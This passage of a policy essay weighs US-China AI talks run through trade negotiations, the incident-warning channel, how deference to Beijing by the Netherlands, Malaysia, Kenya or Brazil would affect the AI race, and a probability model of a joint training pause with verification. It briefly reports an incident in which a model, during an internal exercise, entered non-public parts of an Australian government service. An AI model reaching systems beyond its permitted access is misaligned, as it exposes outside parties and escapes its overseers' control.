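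It is also not much of a bargain yet, because the two sides have proposed concessions on tariffs but few on AI. The tariff cuts, on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, are still to be finalised. On AI, they have promised to talk, to warn each other of accidents and to avoid something that neither military is likely to want. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that easy results could build trust. That may be so, but a deal on farm trade would not show Washington whether Beijing would stop a training run.

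The talks are closer to crisis management, in which rivals keep competing but try not to misunderstand each other. Bessent said openly that American labs had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between that and the promise on military decisions, and he is right, because the promise leaves both sides free to race.

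Crisis management could still lead to a bargain. If the two sides compared methods for testing AI models, each would learn how seriously the other took the risks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests beginning with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. An honest Chinese report of an accident would also be some evidence that Beijing could be trusted with a larger agreement. These steps might raise p in the model a little. Inspections would help much more, but they are not on the agenda Bessent described.

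Running the AI dialogue through the trade talks lets Bessent and He offer each other concessions on chips and tariffs, which safety researchers can't do. But the AI channel might suffer if the trade talks broke down, and a warning about a dangerous model should not depend on whether the two countries have settled a dispute over rare earths. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

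### When other countries defer

Deference by Washington would directly change what the leading labs do. Very few other governments have that power, and deference by most other governments would affect the race through chips.

An American ally that deferred to Beijing on everything would mostly speed China up. The Netherlands, for example, is home to the chip-machine maker ASML. If the Dutch government adopted Beijing's view that export controls are unjust and let ASML sell its best machines to Chinese factories, Chinese labs would have more compute after a few years. American labs would not slow down, but their lead would shrink. If the Dutch government instead adopted Beijing's warnings about loss of control, it would probably call for mandatory testing of frontier models, which it has already done without Beijing's advice.

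Malaysia has less freedom to defer to Beijing than the Netherlands does. It signed the agreement to found WAICO, and its government may well agree with Beijing about remote access to chips. But Washington enforces its new rule by licensing the chips themselves, so a data centre in Johor that ignored the rule could struggle to buy more. Huawei makes too few chips to replace them all.

Kenya, which has no frontier labs and makes no advanced chips, could defer to Beijing completely without changing the race much. It could vote with China at the UN for limits on AI, but Trump would probably ignore the vote. It could also choose Chinese models, but that would earn Chinese labs little if it downloaded them for free.

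These countries share the risk of an accident, but the new incident channel does not include them. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records. If a more serious incident of this kind happened now, Washington might alert Beijing through the channel, but the agreement would not require it to alert Canberra. Other governments could reasonably ask both sides for copies of any alert that concerns them.

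They may also want a longer American pause than Washington does, for reasons of their own. Suppose that Brazil doesn't care who leads, and that the American official is the one who counts a Chinese lead as 10 points of accident risk. Without verification, Brazil would favour the twelve-month stop if the chance of Chinese reciprocation was above 62%, and the official only if it was above 79%. At 70%, Brazil would favour the stop and the official would not, even if they agreed on every fact. Beijing, which gains from its own lead, would favour the stop at a much lower chance, anything above 38% if it valued that lead at 5 points. Brazil would therefore be making a mistake if it adopted either the official's answer or Beijing's.

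Brazil could do more for a joint slowdown by helping to verify it than by repeating Beijing's request. If inspectors from countries that neither side controls gave America a 50% chance of catching a breach in time, the minimum chance of reciprocation the American official would need to favour the longer stop would fall from 79% to 65%. At a 70% chance of reciprocation, both Brazil and the official would then favour the longer stop.
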